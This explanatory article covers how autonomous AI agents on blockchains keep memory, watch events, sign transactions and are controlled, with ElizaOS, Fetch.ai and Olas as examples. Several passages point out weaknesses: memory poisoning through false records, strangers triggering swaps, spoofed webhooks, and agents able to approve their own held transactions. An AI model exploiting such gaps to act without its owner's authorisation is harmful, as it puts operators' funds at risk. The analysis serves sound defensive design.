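# Persistent autonomous agents on blockchains: how they remember, observe, act and are controlled

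## What software needs to observe and act on a blockchain

A persistent autonomous agent on a blockchain is a program that runs for weeks or months, keeps a memory, watches the blockchain for events and moves assets there without a person approving each step. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, repeatedly reads the agent's situation and chooses the next action, and ordinary software carries it out. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and runs its software. People have built such agents to trade, manage loans and look after treasuries (the pools of assets that projects hold). One framework for building them is ElizaOS, which its developers presented in January 2025 as an operating system for agents.

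### Accounts, keys and transactions

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no bank or other authority holding the master copy. The computers group transactions into blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. The computers follow a set of rules, called a consensus protocol, to agree on which block comes next. Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), also runs programs on the ledger. Other blockchains are broadly similar but differ in the details of accounts and fees.

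An account on Ethereum has an address and a balance. An ordinary account is controlled by its private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software derives a public key from the private key and the address from the public key, and nobody can work backwards. According to *Ethereum accounts* in the Ethereum developer documentation, a person holds keys, not currency, because the funds never leave the ledger. Anyone with the key can spend the balance, including a program that has the key in a configuration file and a thief who copies the file.

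A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. It names a recipient and an amount, and it may carry data for a program to read. The sender also pays a fee for the computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. In an example on the Ethereum documentation's *Transactions* page, a plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 200 gwei each (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), so it costs 4,200,000 gwei, or 0.0042 ETH. An agent normally needs its own ETH for these fees, and if it runs out, it can still read the blockchain but can't send transactions.

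A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds assets and runs when a transaction calls one of its functions. It has an address and a balance but no private key. Its code alone determines what happens to the assets. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from the Ethereum documentation, uses Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, which always produces the snack when given the right money and selection. A token is an asset that exists as an entry in a smart contract's table of balances. USDC is a token whose issuer aims to keep each unit worth one US dollar. Sending someone 100 USDC means calling a function of the USDC contract that subtracts 100 from the sender's balance and adds 100 to the recipient's.

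Nobody can cancel a transaction after it has gone through. The network promotes the block containing it first to "justified" and then to "finalized". Altering a finalized block would take an attack on the whole network, which would cost many billions of dollars according to *Transactions*. The recipient of a mistaken payment may choose to send it back, and some contracts give an administrator power over the assets inside them, but both remedies are new transactions that depend on someone else's willingness to help.

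*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, contrasts this with an ordinary request to a web service. A program that sends a weather service the wrong request gets a useless answer and can try again, but one that signs the wrong transaction has spent the money. A web service's owner can also issue a key that permits only certain requests, whereas an ordinary blockchain key gives full control of its account. Smart accounts, which a smart contract governs, allow narrower limits. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of AI agents for blockchains, adds that even a slight ambiguity in a user's request can lead to a costly transfer.

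### Why the model runs off-chain

A smart contract runs only when a transaction calls it, and that transaction has to come from an account with a key. If the price of a loan's collateral falls, the contract managing the loan does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction.

A contract also cannot look anything up outside the blockchain, because every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same code. Cyfrin, which trains smart contract developers, gives the example of a temperature reading. If one computer fetches 25°C and another fetches 25.1°C a millisecond later, the two disagree about the state of the ledger. Contracts instead get prices and other outside facts through oracles, services that bring off-chain data onto the blockchain.

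The same requirement is a problem for a language model, because its output can differ between runs on identical input. It also needs far more computation than a blockchain can supply. *Understanding AI Agents in Crypto*, by the oracle provider Chainlink, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model runs off-chain on ordinary computers and only the resulting action goes on-chain. Outsiders can therefore verify that an account signed a trade and for how much, but not whether a model, a fixed script or a person chose the trade.

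An agent's runtime is the off-chain software that keeps it going. It repeats a loop: observe the situation, recall relevant records, have the model decide, act, and record the outcome. The runtime has to record and recall because a language model keeps nothing between calls. Each call takes in text, called the context, and produces more text without changing the model. If an agent repaid part of a loan on Monday, that can affect Tuesday's decision only if the runtime puts a saved note of it into Tuesday's context or reads the loan afresh from the blockchain. The blockchain records the repayment but not the reason for it, so plans, lessons and the operator's preferences need storage elsewhere. These saved records are the agent's persistent memory. Because a context has a maximum length, after some months the runtime has to select which records to include.

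Algithami divides the loop more finely, into observing, reasoning, planning, authorizing, executing and verifying. Authorizing covers any check between the plan and the signature, such as a person's confirmation, a spending limit, a list of permitted recipients or a trial run of the transaction. Verifying means checking balances and events afterwards to see whether the transaction did what was planned. Algithami advises that agents update their long-term memory only after verifying the transaction and once it is sufficiently final. The network can still drop a recent block, and an agent that had already recorded "loan repaid" would carry the error into later decisions.

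### From an event to a confirmed transaction

The runtime observes the blockchain by connecting to a node, a computer with a copy of the blockchain, and sending it requests in a standard format. It can request the present state, such as an account's balance, or history, such as old blocks. Much of what an agent reacts to is on-chain events, which are log entries that a smart contract emits when something happens. Contracts cannot read these logs, which exist for outside software. The runtime can request only one kind of event from one contract, such as every repayment of a loan. Reading incurs no transaction fee, but the agent sees only what the node returns, and the node often belongs to a commercial provider. For important facts, Algithami recommends querying several independent providers and flagging any disagreement.

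Next the runtime has to encode the decision as bytes. The first four bytes of a call identify the function and come from a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the function's name and argument types. The arguments follow, with each simple value padded to 32 bytes. *Transactions* breaks down a real token transfer in which the first four bytes are a9059cbb, the code for "transfer". The recipient's address comes next, followed by the amount in the token's smallest units, which is 3b0559f4 in hexadecimal, or 990,206,452. That is about 990 tokens if the token has six decimal places, but nearly ten million if it has two. If the model or the runtime gets the decimals wrong, the transaction is still valid, and the network will execute it as long as the balance is large enough.

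The runtime then adds fee limits and a nonce, a counter that goes up by one with each transaction from the account. It signs the transaction with the private key or passes it to a separate wallet service to sign. The network executes only one transaction per nonce, so nobody can reuse an old signed payment.

After signing, the runtime broadcasts the transaction to a public pool, where it waits for a validator, one of the computers that assemble blocks, to include it. Cobo, a wallet company, says a first confirmation on Ethereum takes about 12 seconds. During the wait, other programs can read the transaction and exploit it. If it is a large purchase, they can buy first, let the purchase push the price up, and sell straight afterwards. Agents are good targets because they trade often and predictably. The standard protection is to include the worst acceptable price in the call, so the contract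 refuses anything worse. Some agents also send their transactions through private channels.

MetaMask's *Ethereum JSON-RPC API*, documentation from the maker of a cryptocurrency wallet, distinguishes between network connection failures, requests that the node cannot process, and errors inside the smart contract. When a contract refuses a call, it "reverts", and the blockchain undoes every change the call made. According to Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*, which documents a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, any transaction included in a block is charged a fee, even if it reverts, but one that is never included is not. The runtime checks whether a transaction succeeded by fetching its receipt, which has a status of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

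If the connection drops just after the runtime sends a payment, the runtime cannot determine whether the payment reached the network. Resending it with the same nonce is safe because at most one of the two transactions can take effect, whereas using a new nonce risks paying twice. A runtime that only reports "error" to the model and lets it try again may send the retry with a new nonce.

### A loan that needs watching

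Aave, a lending service made of smart contracts, lets people borrow against collateral worth more than the loan. Aave's *Health Factor* defines the measure of a loan's safety:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is a fraction that Aave's governance sets for each kind of collateral. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH at $2,000 each and borrows $12,000 in a dollar token, and the threshold is 0.8. The health factor is 20,000 × 0.8 ÷ 12,000, or 1.33. The table leaves out interest.

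| Price of ETH | Collateral | Debt | Health factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 1.33 |
| $1,600 | $16,000 | $12,000 | 1.07 |
| $1,600, after repaying $2,400 | $16,000 | $9,600 | 1.33 |
| $1,500, with no repayment | $15,000 | $12,000 | 1.00 |
| $1,425, with no repayment | $14,250 | $12,000 | 0.95 |

If ETH falls below $1,500, the health factor drops under 1 and anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Aave lets a liquidator repay up to half of a loan this size while the health factor is above 0.95, and all of it at 0.95 or below. With ETH at $1,490 and a 5 percent bonus, a liquidator could repay $6,000 and take ETH worth $6,300. The borrower would be $300 worse off and would have in effect sold more than four ETH at a low price.

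An agent managing this loan would first read the health factor from Aave's main contract, which is free. With the health factor at 1.07 and an operator's target of, say, 1.33, the debt could be at most 12,800 ÷ 1.333, or $9,600, so the agent would need to repay $2,400. It could instead reach the target by adding collateral, but that would take another 2.5 ETH, worth $4,000. Repaying normally takes two transactions. According to Aave's documentation, the borrower must first approve the contract to take the tokens and then call its "repay" function, which fails without the approval. After repaying, the agent would read the health factor again and save a note of what it did.

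None of this requires a language model. Aave points borrowers to a tool that repays automatically, and liquidators use custom bots to compete with each other. For a rule such as "repay when the health factor falls below 1.1", a fixed script is cheaper, faster and easier to test. A model could help with decisions that depend on text or on weighing unlike options, though these are also the decisions where its mistakes are hardest to foresee. Examples include choosing which asset to sell to raise the $2,400 and deciding whether to believe a report that a price oracle has broken.

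### Questions, instructions and goals

Romandini and colleagues classify agents by what the user gives them. A conversational agent gets a question, such as "what is my health factor?", and typically only reads data. An instruction-following agent gets a command, such as "repay 2,400 USDC", and turns it into a transaction, often with a confirmation step. A goal-directed agent gets an objective, such as "keep this loan safe", and decides what to do and when, over many steps. In 2025 Romandini and colleagues called goal-directed agents largely experimental. Two of their examples date from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so an agent can pursue a goal on a blockchain without a language model.

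These agents can all be described with one four-layer architecture. The application layer is the chat window or other interface that captures what the user wants. The agent layer contains the language model, its memory, and components that make a plan, check it, pick the software tools to carry it out and save the results to memory. The blockchain interaction layer contains the connections to nodes and wallets, and any step where a person approves a transaction. The blockchain layer executes the transaction. A conversational agent and a goal-directed one can share every layer except the agent layer.

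The classification fits frameworks less neatly. Romandini and colleagues list ElizaOS as instruction-following, but also describe it as supporting long-running agents that observe events and adapt their behaviour. A developer can build more than one kind of agent with the same framework, so the labels suit a particular deployment better than the framework itself.

Algithami instead sorts systems by the agent's authority. At the lowest level, the agent only reads and reports. At the next, it drafts transactions for a person to sign. With delegated execution, it signs transactions itself, within limits that a smart account enforces. With autonomous signing, it has broad power to sign without approval of each action, and safety depends on how well the operator protects the key and on any rules the signing service applies. In the last arrangement, several agents share the decision. For example,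 one proposes a transaction, another checks it and a third executes it. The survey also identifies five trust boundaries, where data or authority passes from one party to another. These are between the user and the agent, the agent and the model provider, the agent and its data sources, the agent and whatever signs for it, and the signed transaction and the route it takes to the blockchain. A failure at any of them can lead to a bad transaction even if the model reasons correctly.

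This scheme is more useful than the first for working out who can stop an agent, because it tracks who has the power to sign. Algithami's comparison is limited as evidence because one person classified the systems, mainly from official documentation and reference code. It covers what the designs permit, not how operators run them.

### Long-running, unsupervised, independent

People use "autonomous" for at least three properties, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

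A program's ability to run for a long time depends on its runtime and memory. For example, a program can check a loan every minute for a year and email a warning when the price falls, without being able to move any funds.

Software has authority when it can act without approval. A script that starts up, sells one ETH without asking anybody and shuts down has authority for a few seconds. A far more capable agent may lack it. *Lend and borrow with Aave V3*, MetaMask's guide for people whose agents use its wallet, has the agent look up the debt, prepare the repayment and confirm with the user before sending it. The agent could work this way for months with a human in the loop.

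Independence from an operator is much rarer, and harder to achieve, than running continuously or acting without human intervention. The loan agent might run for a year and sign every repayment unasked, but its operator could still switch off the server, edit the memory, cancel the account with the model's supplier or use a copy of the key to empty the wallet. Chainlink describes crypto agents as continuous, free of human intervention and self-contained, as if these properties went together, but also notes that an agent's wallet needs funding and secure management. Removing the operator's powers takes separate measures, such as keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read, though the owner can still unplug the machine.

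## ElizaOS: how one runtime remembers, observes and acts

ElizaOS is an open-source runtime for agents, written in TypeScript and maintained by an organisation that spells its name elizaOS. In a January 2025 paper, when the software was still called Eliza, its developers argued that no existing agent framework connected smoothly to blockchain applications.

The software has changed a lot since the paper. elizaOS has archived versions 0.x and 1.x, and version 2.0.3 came out as a stable release in May 2026, according to NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3*. In the paper, "operating system" meant a program that manages agents on an ordinary computer. By August 2026, the term also covered the versions of Linux and Android that elizaOS distributed, which give the software control of a whole device. Running an agent doesn't require them.

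### The parts

In the 2025 design, everything else connects to a central runtime. The operator describes the agent's personality and background knowledge in a structured text file called a character file. Clients connect the runtime to Discord, Telegram and X, so one agent can talk to people on several platforms. A database adapter translates the runtime's requests to store or find records into commands for a particular database, so the operator can change databases without rewriting the agent.

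Plugins supply most of what the agent can do. The documentation for elizaOS version 0.25.9 distinguishes actions, providers and evaluators. An action is something the agent can do, such as swapping one token for another. A provider adds information, such as a wallet balance, to the context. An evaluator examines a conversation afterwards and tracks facts and goals.

Blockchain support is optional in ElizaOS. Without a blockchain plugin, an agent is a chatbot with a memory. It can trade once its operator installs a suitable plugin and gives it a private key. The operator also chooses the language model, which can run on their own machine or on a commercial provider's servers.

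### One message through the pipeline

Suppose the operator of a trading agent writes to it on Telegram: "Swap 100 USDC for ETH if ETH is still below $2,000." The Telegram client converts the message into a record with the text, the sender and the conversation it came from. According to elizaOS's *Memory & State*, the runtime stores this record before the model reads anything, so the agent's memory also includes messages it refuses.

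Next the runtime runs the providers. One fetches the wallet's balances, another the price of ETH, and others the recent conversation and any older records that look relevant. The runtime joins their output into a single text, which is the only information the model receives. If the price provider returns yesterday's figure, the model will probably treat it as today's.

The context also lists the actions available to the agent. The model replies with text and the name of an action, such as EXECUTE_SWAP. In a February developer update, elizaOS (2026) reported that many agents accumulate more than 200 actions, and that sending them all to the model makes every call longer and more expensive. A new filter ranks the actions by relevance and passes about 15 to the model. The model cannot choose an action that the filter leaves out, so an agent may now fail at a task even though it has the code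 for it.

The action's handler, which is ordinary code, then identifies the tokens and amount the message refers to, encodes the call, and signs and sends the transaction. Evaluators run last, after the response, according to elizaOS's *Architecture Overview*. One might record that the operator likes to buy ETH below $2,000, or mark a goal as reached.

An evaluator that runs straight after the agent's response can record a purchase that later fails. According to elizaOS's *Wallet API*, the 2026 wallet software reports a trade as "pending" immediately after broadcasting it, and finding out whether the trade succeeded or reverted takes a separate, later request. A developer would have to add a step to follow Algithami's advice and update long-term memory only after verifying the transaction.

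### Storing and finding memories

Every record has an author, a room (the conversation it belongs to) and a time. It usually also has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its text. A separate, smaller model computes the embeddings, and texts about similar things get similar lists. To find relevant records, the runtime computes the embedding of the current message and compares it with the stored ones. The developer documentation, in elizaOS's *Memory and State*, uses a standard measure called cosine similarity:

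similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the denominator divides out the arrows' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Embeddings in the 2026 version have 768 numbers by default, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the message "is my loan safe?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a note about a past repayment has (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96. A note about a football match at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity to the message of 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0, and stays out of the context.

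In early 2025, the sample search in elizaOS's *Memory Management* returned up to ten records with a similarity of at least 0.8. The 2026 version can combine similarity with a search for matching words. The example settings in elizaOS's *Memory* weight similarity at 0.6 and word matches at 0.4, and require a score of at least 0.7. If both parts run from 0 to 1 and the minimum applies to the total, a record with a similarity of 0.75 can enter the context if its word score is 0.9, for a total of 0.81, but not if its word score is 0.4, for a total of 0.61. Word matching probably helps blockchain agents more than most, because an address has to match exactly and has hardly any meaning for an embedding to capture.

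Neither score measures whether a record is true. "The loan is repaid" and "the loan is not repaid" are about the same thing and share nearly all their words, so both would score highly for a question about the loan. Attackers who plant false records in an agent's memory rely on this.

The runtime adds recent messages to the context without searching for them. The default window is 32 messages, according to elizaOS, and the sample code stops adding messages once they reach 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words, not assets). Contexts still grow, and in another February update, elizaOS (2026) traced the largest growth to recent messages and "reflections", the agent's notes on its own conversations, rather than to the long lists of actions.

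An agent that runs for months therefore has to forget things, and the choice of what to forget can affect how it handles money. Sample code in *Memory & State* deletes messages after 30 days. When a room has more than 1,000 facts, the code keeps the 1,000 with the highest values of

score = confidence ÷ age

where confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the software assigns when it extracts the fact. Age counts for far more than confidence in this formula. Suppose the operator said 90 days ago that the agent must never sell its ETH, and the software stored this with a confidence of 0.95. Its score is 0.95 ÷ 90, or about 0.01. A wild guess from yesterday with a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.1, ten times as much, and the clean-up would delete the operator's rule first. Another sample has the model summarise messages more than a week old and then deletes the originals. If the summary leaves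 out why the agent sold something, that reason is gone for good.

These are samples for developers to adapt, and a given agent may use none of them. Some have clearly had little testing. One formula in the developer documentation gives the importance of old memories a "half-life" of a week, but it leaves 37 percent after a week instead of 50.

The records sit in a database on the operator's machine. If certain kinds of damage stop the default database from starting, the runtime renames the database's folder, creates an empty one and tries again, as elizaOS describes. The agent can then run, but it has no memories until someone restores the old folder. It would still have its wallet, because the private key is in a different file.

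### What users share, and what "adapting" means

An agent that talks on Discord and Telegram can keep the records from both in one database. *Your Agentic Operating System*, on the elizaOS website, describes a division into Worlds, such as a Discord server, and Rooms, such as a channel or a private chat. These labels let the runtime search by room, to find what everybody said there, or by user, to find what one person said anywhere. A search with neither restriction may cover the whole store. The first search example in *Memory & State* has neither, only a phrase and a limit of ten results.

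Agents can also share records. *Memory and State*, a documentation page hosted by Mintlify, lists the scopes "shared", "private" and "room", and a shared record is open to every agent in the room.

Sharing memory across platforms is useful when a customer moves between them, but it is riskier when the agent has a wallet, because a stranger's message in a public channel may end up in the same store as the owner's instructions. Developers were still adding database-level separation between users to version 2 in February 2026. A project digest from elizaOS (2026) listed the remaining work, including tests that one user cannot read or change another's records. This separation would not help when the agent deliberately reads a whole public room for context.

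According to the project, memory lets an agent learn and evolve. Suppose the operator writes on Monday, "I never want to hold more than 5 ETH," and an evaluator stores this as a fact. When somebody suggests buying 10 ETH on Thursday, the search finds the fact, the runtime adds it to the context, and the model declines. The agent has adapted in the sense that its new records and context change how it behaves, but nothing in the design retrains the language model.

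One advantage is that the operator can inspect and undo what the agent has learned. The elizaOS documentation index lists commands to read an agent's memories, change one or delete them all. If the operator deletes Monday's fact, the agent will probably consider the purchase as if nobody had objected. The operator can also replace the language model and keep the memories.

A remembered rule is weak protection, though, because it works only if the search finds it and the model then follows it. If the operator must not hold more than 5 ETH, the limit has to be in code that runs before the transaction, or in a smart account.

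### How it watches a blockchain

The 2026 version reads wallet balances through commercial data services, using Alchemy for Ethereum and four related blockchains, and Helius for Solana. According to elizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto*, the software looks up details for only the first 50 tokens with a balance on each Alchemy chain. Strangers can send worthless tokens to any address, so a busy wallet may well hold more than 50. Requests time out after 15 seconds, and the software reports an error for that blockchain. If the operator forgot to enter the data service's key, however, the software returns an empty value instead of an error, and a carelessly written provider could present this to the model as an empty wallet.

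Something also has to prompt the agent to look. A user's message can do this, because the providers run before the model answers. For unattended work, elizaOS's *Autonomous Mode* describes a loop in which the agent observes, decides and acts between conversations. Triggers wake the agent at fixed intervals, at set times or once at a chosen moment. The runtime inserts each trigger's instruction into the loop immediately or at the next cycle. In the earlier Aave loan example, the operator could set a trigger with the instruction "read the health factor and repay if it is below 1.1".

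The shortest interval between checks is one minute, according to elizaOS's *Tutorial*. In that time, Ethereum adds about five blocks and the price of ETH can change substantially. Checking every minute would also require at least 1,440 model calls a day, nearly all of which would lead to no action.

None of the trigger types responds directly to an on-chain event, but a developer can add this ability with a webhook, a web address that an outside service calls when something happens. ElizaOS plugins can provide webhooks, so a data service could watch the lending contract and call the agent when someone repays or liquidates a loan. The plugin would have to check that the call came from the data service. Otherwise, anyone who found the address could send the agent false reports of on-chain events.

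As the loop's short-term memory, the runtime caches the agent's last 240 events and gives the model at most ten recent thoughts, actions and tool results at each cycle. This helps the agent continue what it was doing, but the cache is lost on restart. A purchase made eleven steps ago is no longer in the list, so the model gets information about it only if a search finds a record or a provider reads the balance again.

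The agent can create a trigger when a user asks for one in chat. By default, each creator can have up to 100 active triggers, and the operator can limit how often each one runs. These limits prevent runaway schedules and large bills for model calls, but they do not cap how much money the agent spends. The trigger system is on by default, according to elizaOS, and autonomy turns on automatically when the software starts without a dashboard, as it often would on a rented server.

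### The swap and its trust score

The 2025 paper illustrates how an agent acts on-chain with an action named EXECUTE_SWAP. A swap exchanges one token for another, normally through a smart contract that holds a supply of both. Before the agent trades, the action's code looks up a trust score, and the agent refuses the swap if the score doesn't meet a threshold.

The score assesses tokens and recommenders, the people who suggest tokens to the agent. This check is reasonable because anyone can create a token in minutes, and many are frauds whose creators sell their own holdings as soon as others have bought. An agent in a public chat will encounter many of them. The comparison also runs in ordinary code, so a persuasive message to the model cannot override it, provided the score is sound.

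But the score does not assess whether the owner of the funds authorised the trade. With a threshold of 0.7 (the numbers here are only for illustration), four requests would turn out like this:

| Who asks for the swap | Token's trust score | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.9 | Swap goes ahead |
| Owner | 0.3 | Agent refuses |
| Stranger | 0.9 | Swap goes ahead |
| Stranger | 0.3 | Agent refuses |

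The stranger gets the same result as the owner. A recommender's record could lower the score for an unknown stranger, but someone with a long history of good suggestions still has no right to spend another person's money. The check would be even less useful for plain transfers. If a thief asks an agent to send 10,000 USDC to a new address, USDC would presumably score well because it is a reputable token.

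To close this gap, the software must identify the sender of the request and check their permissions before the handler signs anything. A developer can write this check into an action. The trust score does not replace it.

### Permissions in the 2026 version

By 2026 the project had added controls closer to the point of signing. elizaOS says its wallet functions have "approval boundaries", which its technical guides explain. These boundaries depend heavily on how the operator sets up the software.

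By default, the private key is stored unencrypted in a configuration file that only the computer account running the software can open. While the agent runs, the key is also in the program's environment settings, which plugins and any other code in the same program can normally read. *Wallet & Crypto* warns that creating a new wallet overwrites the old key for that type of blockchain and that the software keeps no backup. An operator who has not exported the old key first loses the funds in that account.

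A remote signing service offers better protection. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the key, and submits unsigned transactions to the service. The service checks each one against a signing policy and returns a signed transaction or a refusal. The defaults are:

| Rule | Default |
|---|---|
| Largest value per transaction | 0.1 ETH |
| Transactions per hour | 10 |
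| Transactions per day | 50 |
| Value above which a person must approve | 0.01 ETH |
| Permitted blockchains, contracts and functions | All |

A transaction that needs approval waits five minutes by default for a person to approve it, then expires. An agent can spend up to 0.5 ETH a day without approval if each transaction is 0.01 ETH or less. If a person approves every larger transaction, the agent can spend at most 5 ETH a day.

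These limits apply only to a transaction's ETH value. A token transfer normally has an ETH value of zero and carries its amount in the call data, which none of the rules that elizaOS lists checks for an amount. Under the defaults, an agent with a million USDC could apparently send all of it in one transaction without a person's approval. An operator can prevent this by requiring confirmation for every transaction, or by listing the contracts and functions that the agent may use. However, such a list does not limit amounts, so an agent with permission to transfer USDC could transfer any quantity.

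The hourly and daily totals can also be too low. The policy runs in the program's working memory, so a restart presumably resets the totals to zero. They include a signature only if the surrounding software reports it to the policy.

For trades and transfers on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain, elizaOS documents a separate control called the trade permission mode. A command that applies the project's recommended production settings changes this mode to "user-sign-only". The software then prepares each transaction and returns it unsigned for a person to sign. In Algithami's classification, the agent only drafts transactions. To let it trade on its own, the operator has to choose a more permissive mode and keep a key on the machine, and the request has to include an explicit confirmation. The agent's software can supply that confirmation itself, so a person doesn't have to approve each trade.

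The mode can treat the agent's requests differently from a person's. It tells them apart by an optional label that the calling software attaches. If a plugin leaves the label off, the agent's request may get the permissions meant for a person.

Operators can instead pass signing to Steward, an external policy service that approves a transaction, rejects it or holds it for review. This is an improvement because it moves the decision outside the agent's own program. But the commands for approving held transactions and changing Steward's rules are available through the same interface as the trading commands. Steward offers little protection if the agent, or somebody who has taken control of it, can approve held transactions or change the rules.

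All of these controls are off-chain, so a thief who copies the key can ignore every limit in the table. The operator can also loosen the limits at any time, and people who have entrusted money to the agent would see no sign of the change on the blockchain. The operator can turn on an audit log that records requests, refusals and approvals, up to 5,000 entries, but this log is also kept on the operator's system.

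The same operator can end the agent's scheduled runs by switching off autonomy, from the dashboard or with one command. The agent still answers messages and can act on them, so in an emergency the operator should stop it entirely. Neither step cancels a transaction that the software has already broadcast.

### The published results

In the 2025 paper, Eliza scores 19.42 percent on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Its questions have short, checkable answers that usually take several steps to find, such as searching the web and reading a file. The paper lists 29 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024, and 49.33 percent for Langfun, an agent based on a Google library of the same name.

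Eliza was thus well behind both. Its runtime may not have been worse, since a GAIA score also depends on the language model and the search tools. The figures are nearly two years old, and neither the models nor the ElizaOS code behind them is current. GAIA is also a poor test of what the project set out to do, because an agent can be bad at finding obscure facts on the web but good at repaying a loan on time, or the reverse.

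The paper also compares Eliza with other agent frameworks, using the opinions of about 50 developers. Developers are well placed to judge which framework is convenient, which matters here because the project's main aim was to make connecting to blockchains easy. But the sample is small, and developers' opinions may depend on which framework they already use. A survey also can't measure how often an agent signs the wrong transaction, or what it does after accumulating memories for a month.

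## Olas, AIOS and AgentLibOS: other ways to keep an agent running

A conventional operating system such as Linux lets many programs share one computer. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) gives it two core functions: managing the machine's resources and controlling what each program can reach through them. Six narrower functions make it easier to compare agent runtimes:

- Scheduling decides which program runs next and for how long.
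- Separation stops one program from reading or changing another's memory.
- Permissions determine which files, devices and connections each user and program may use.
- Storage keeps data after a program ends or the power fails.
- Recovery returns the system to a consistent state after a crash.
- Audit records who did what, so that somebody can check it later.

An agent with a wallet needs all six. It may miss a price by a minute if scheduling is poor, or expose its private key to a plugin if separation is poor. *Ring-0 by Default*, whose title refers to a processor's most privileged mode, reports that agent products gained operating-system features one at a time between 2022 and 2026, and that the matching protections are still missing or weak. By 2026, coding agents had memory files, schedules and background tasks, and they ran with all of the developer's privileges.

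### Economic agents before language models

Agents with wallets are older than language-model agents, as noted in *AESP* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' payments under human control. *Autonomous Economic Agents as a Second Layer Technology for Blockchains* (Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues at Fetch.ai, 2020) introduced a framework for programs that act for an owner to generate economic value, with little or no interference. Such a program may contain machine learning or just a few if-then rules. *Autonomous Economic Agent Framework* (Minarsch, Favorito and colleagues, 2022) describes one that watches its owner's options (rights to buy or sell at a fixed price) and exercises any that are profitable and due to expire within five minutes.

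The framework puts an agent's abilities into packages called skills. Part of a skill reacts to messages and part runs on a schedule, and the framework limits how long each call may take so that one skill can't block the others. To spend money, a skill has to send a proposed transaction to the Decision Maker, the only component with access to the wallet. In ElizaOS, by contrast, plugins can normally read the private key when it is on the agent's machine.

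The Decision Maker can compare a proposal with the owner's preferences. In a trading competition that Minarsch and colleagues designed in 2020, each agent had to maximise

utility = money + sum over all goods of (weight × ln(quantity held))

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last. If an agent gives a good a weight of 0.5 and holds two units, a third adds 0.5 × (ln 3 − ln 2), or about 0.20, and a fourth adds about 0.14. A Decision Maker with this formula could reject any purchase that costs more than it adds, whichever skill proposed it. Real preferences are harder to write down, and Minarsch and colleagues themselves called the component underdeveloped. The barrier around the wallet is also only a software convention. Skills can run arbitrary Python code in the same program, so a malicious one could probably find the key in memory.

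An agent that only echoed messages handled about 1,630 a second on a four-core server, with a delay of roughly half a millisecond. The framework itself would therefore hardly delay an agent on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds. In a public competition between October 2020 and February 2021, more than 2,000 agents sold weather and transport data in over 110,000 transactions. This is good evidence that outsiders could install and run the software, but not that the agents were useful, because the framework's developers ran the buyer and the transactions took place on a test network.

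Fetch.ai has since built more around the framework. *Fetch.ai* (2025) describes on-chain services, tools for developing and deploying agents, and a layer that combines agents to carry out larger tasks.

### Olas: several operators, one agent

Olas, also called Autonolas, grew out of the same work. One of its founders co-created the Fetch.ai framework, and Olas maintains its own version. The Autonolas whitepaper criticizes off-chain bots run by a single operator because everyone else has to trust that operator. It proposes an "agent service", in which several operators each run a copy of the same agent.

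A service that publishes the price of ETH on a blockchain might run as four copies of one program. Olas' *What is an agent service* describes the program as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of steps with rules for moving between them. Here the steps are to collect prices, compute one value and publish it. The copies share their results through a small private blockchain, which keeps them all at the same step with the same data. If three copies report $2,000, $2,001 and $2,002 and a faulty or dishonest fourth reports $9,000, a service that uses the median gets $2,001.50.

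To publish it, the copies first agree on the exact transaction. They use a public source of random numbers to choose one copy as the "keeper". Every copy signs, and the keeper collects the signatures and sends the transaction to a smart account that the copies control jointly. All the copies then check the outcome. If the keeper does nothing or the transaction fails, they choose another keeper and try again.

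Olas' *FAQ* gives the number of copies that must agree as "2/3 + 1". For N copies, rounding down before adding one, this is

required copies = ⌊2N ÷ 3⌋ + 1

A service with four copies needs three to agree, and one with seven needs five. A thief who breaks into one of the four copies can't move the money, and the other copies ignore messages that don't fit the current step. An Olas governance proposal on the voting site Tally refers to "slashed" service funds, which suggests that the contracts can also confiscate deposits as a penalty.

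The service can't sign anything unless at least three of its four copies are online. This prevents a minority of operators from taking the money, but it also means that a service managing a loan couldn't repay it if two copies went offline while the price of the collateral was falling. Three dishonest operators could still empty the account. The copies also run the same code, so they share its bugs, and if they all use one price provider, they will agree on any wrong price it gives.

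A language model complicates this design because, if each copy called the model separately, the four might propose four different trades and never reach the threshold. A developer could instead have one copy call the model and the others approve its answer. The others could check that the trade stays within fixed limits, but they would have no simple way to check that it is a good one.

According to Olas' *Maintaining and Resetting Consensus in Autonomous Services* (2022), the copies periodically delete the private blockchain and start a new one, because the service needs only a few recent values. The public blockchain still keeps the transactions, but somebody investigating a bad trade months later might not find the data that led to it.

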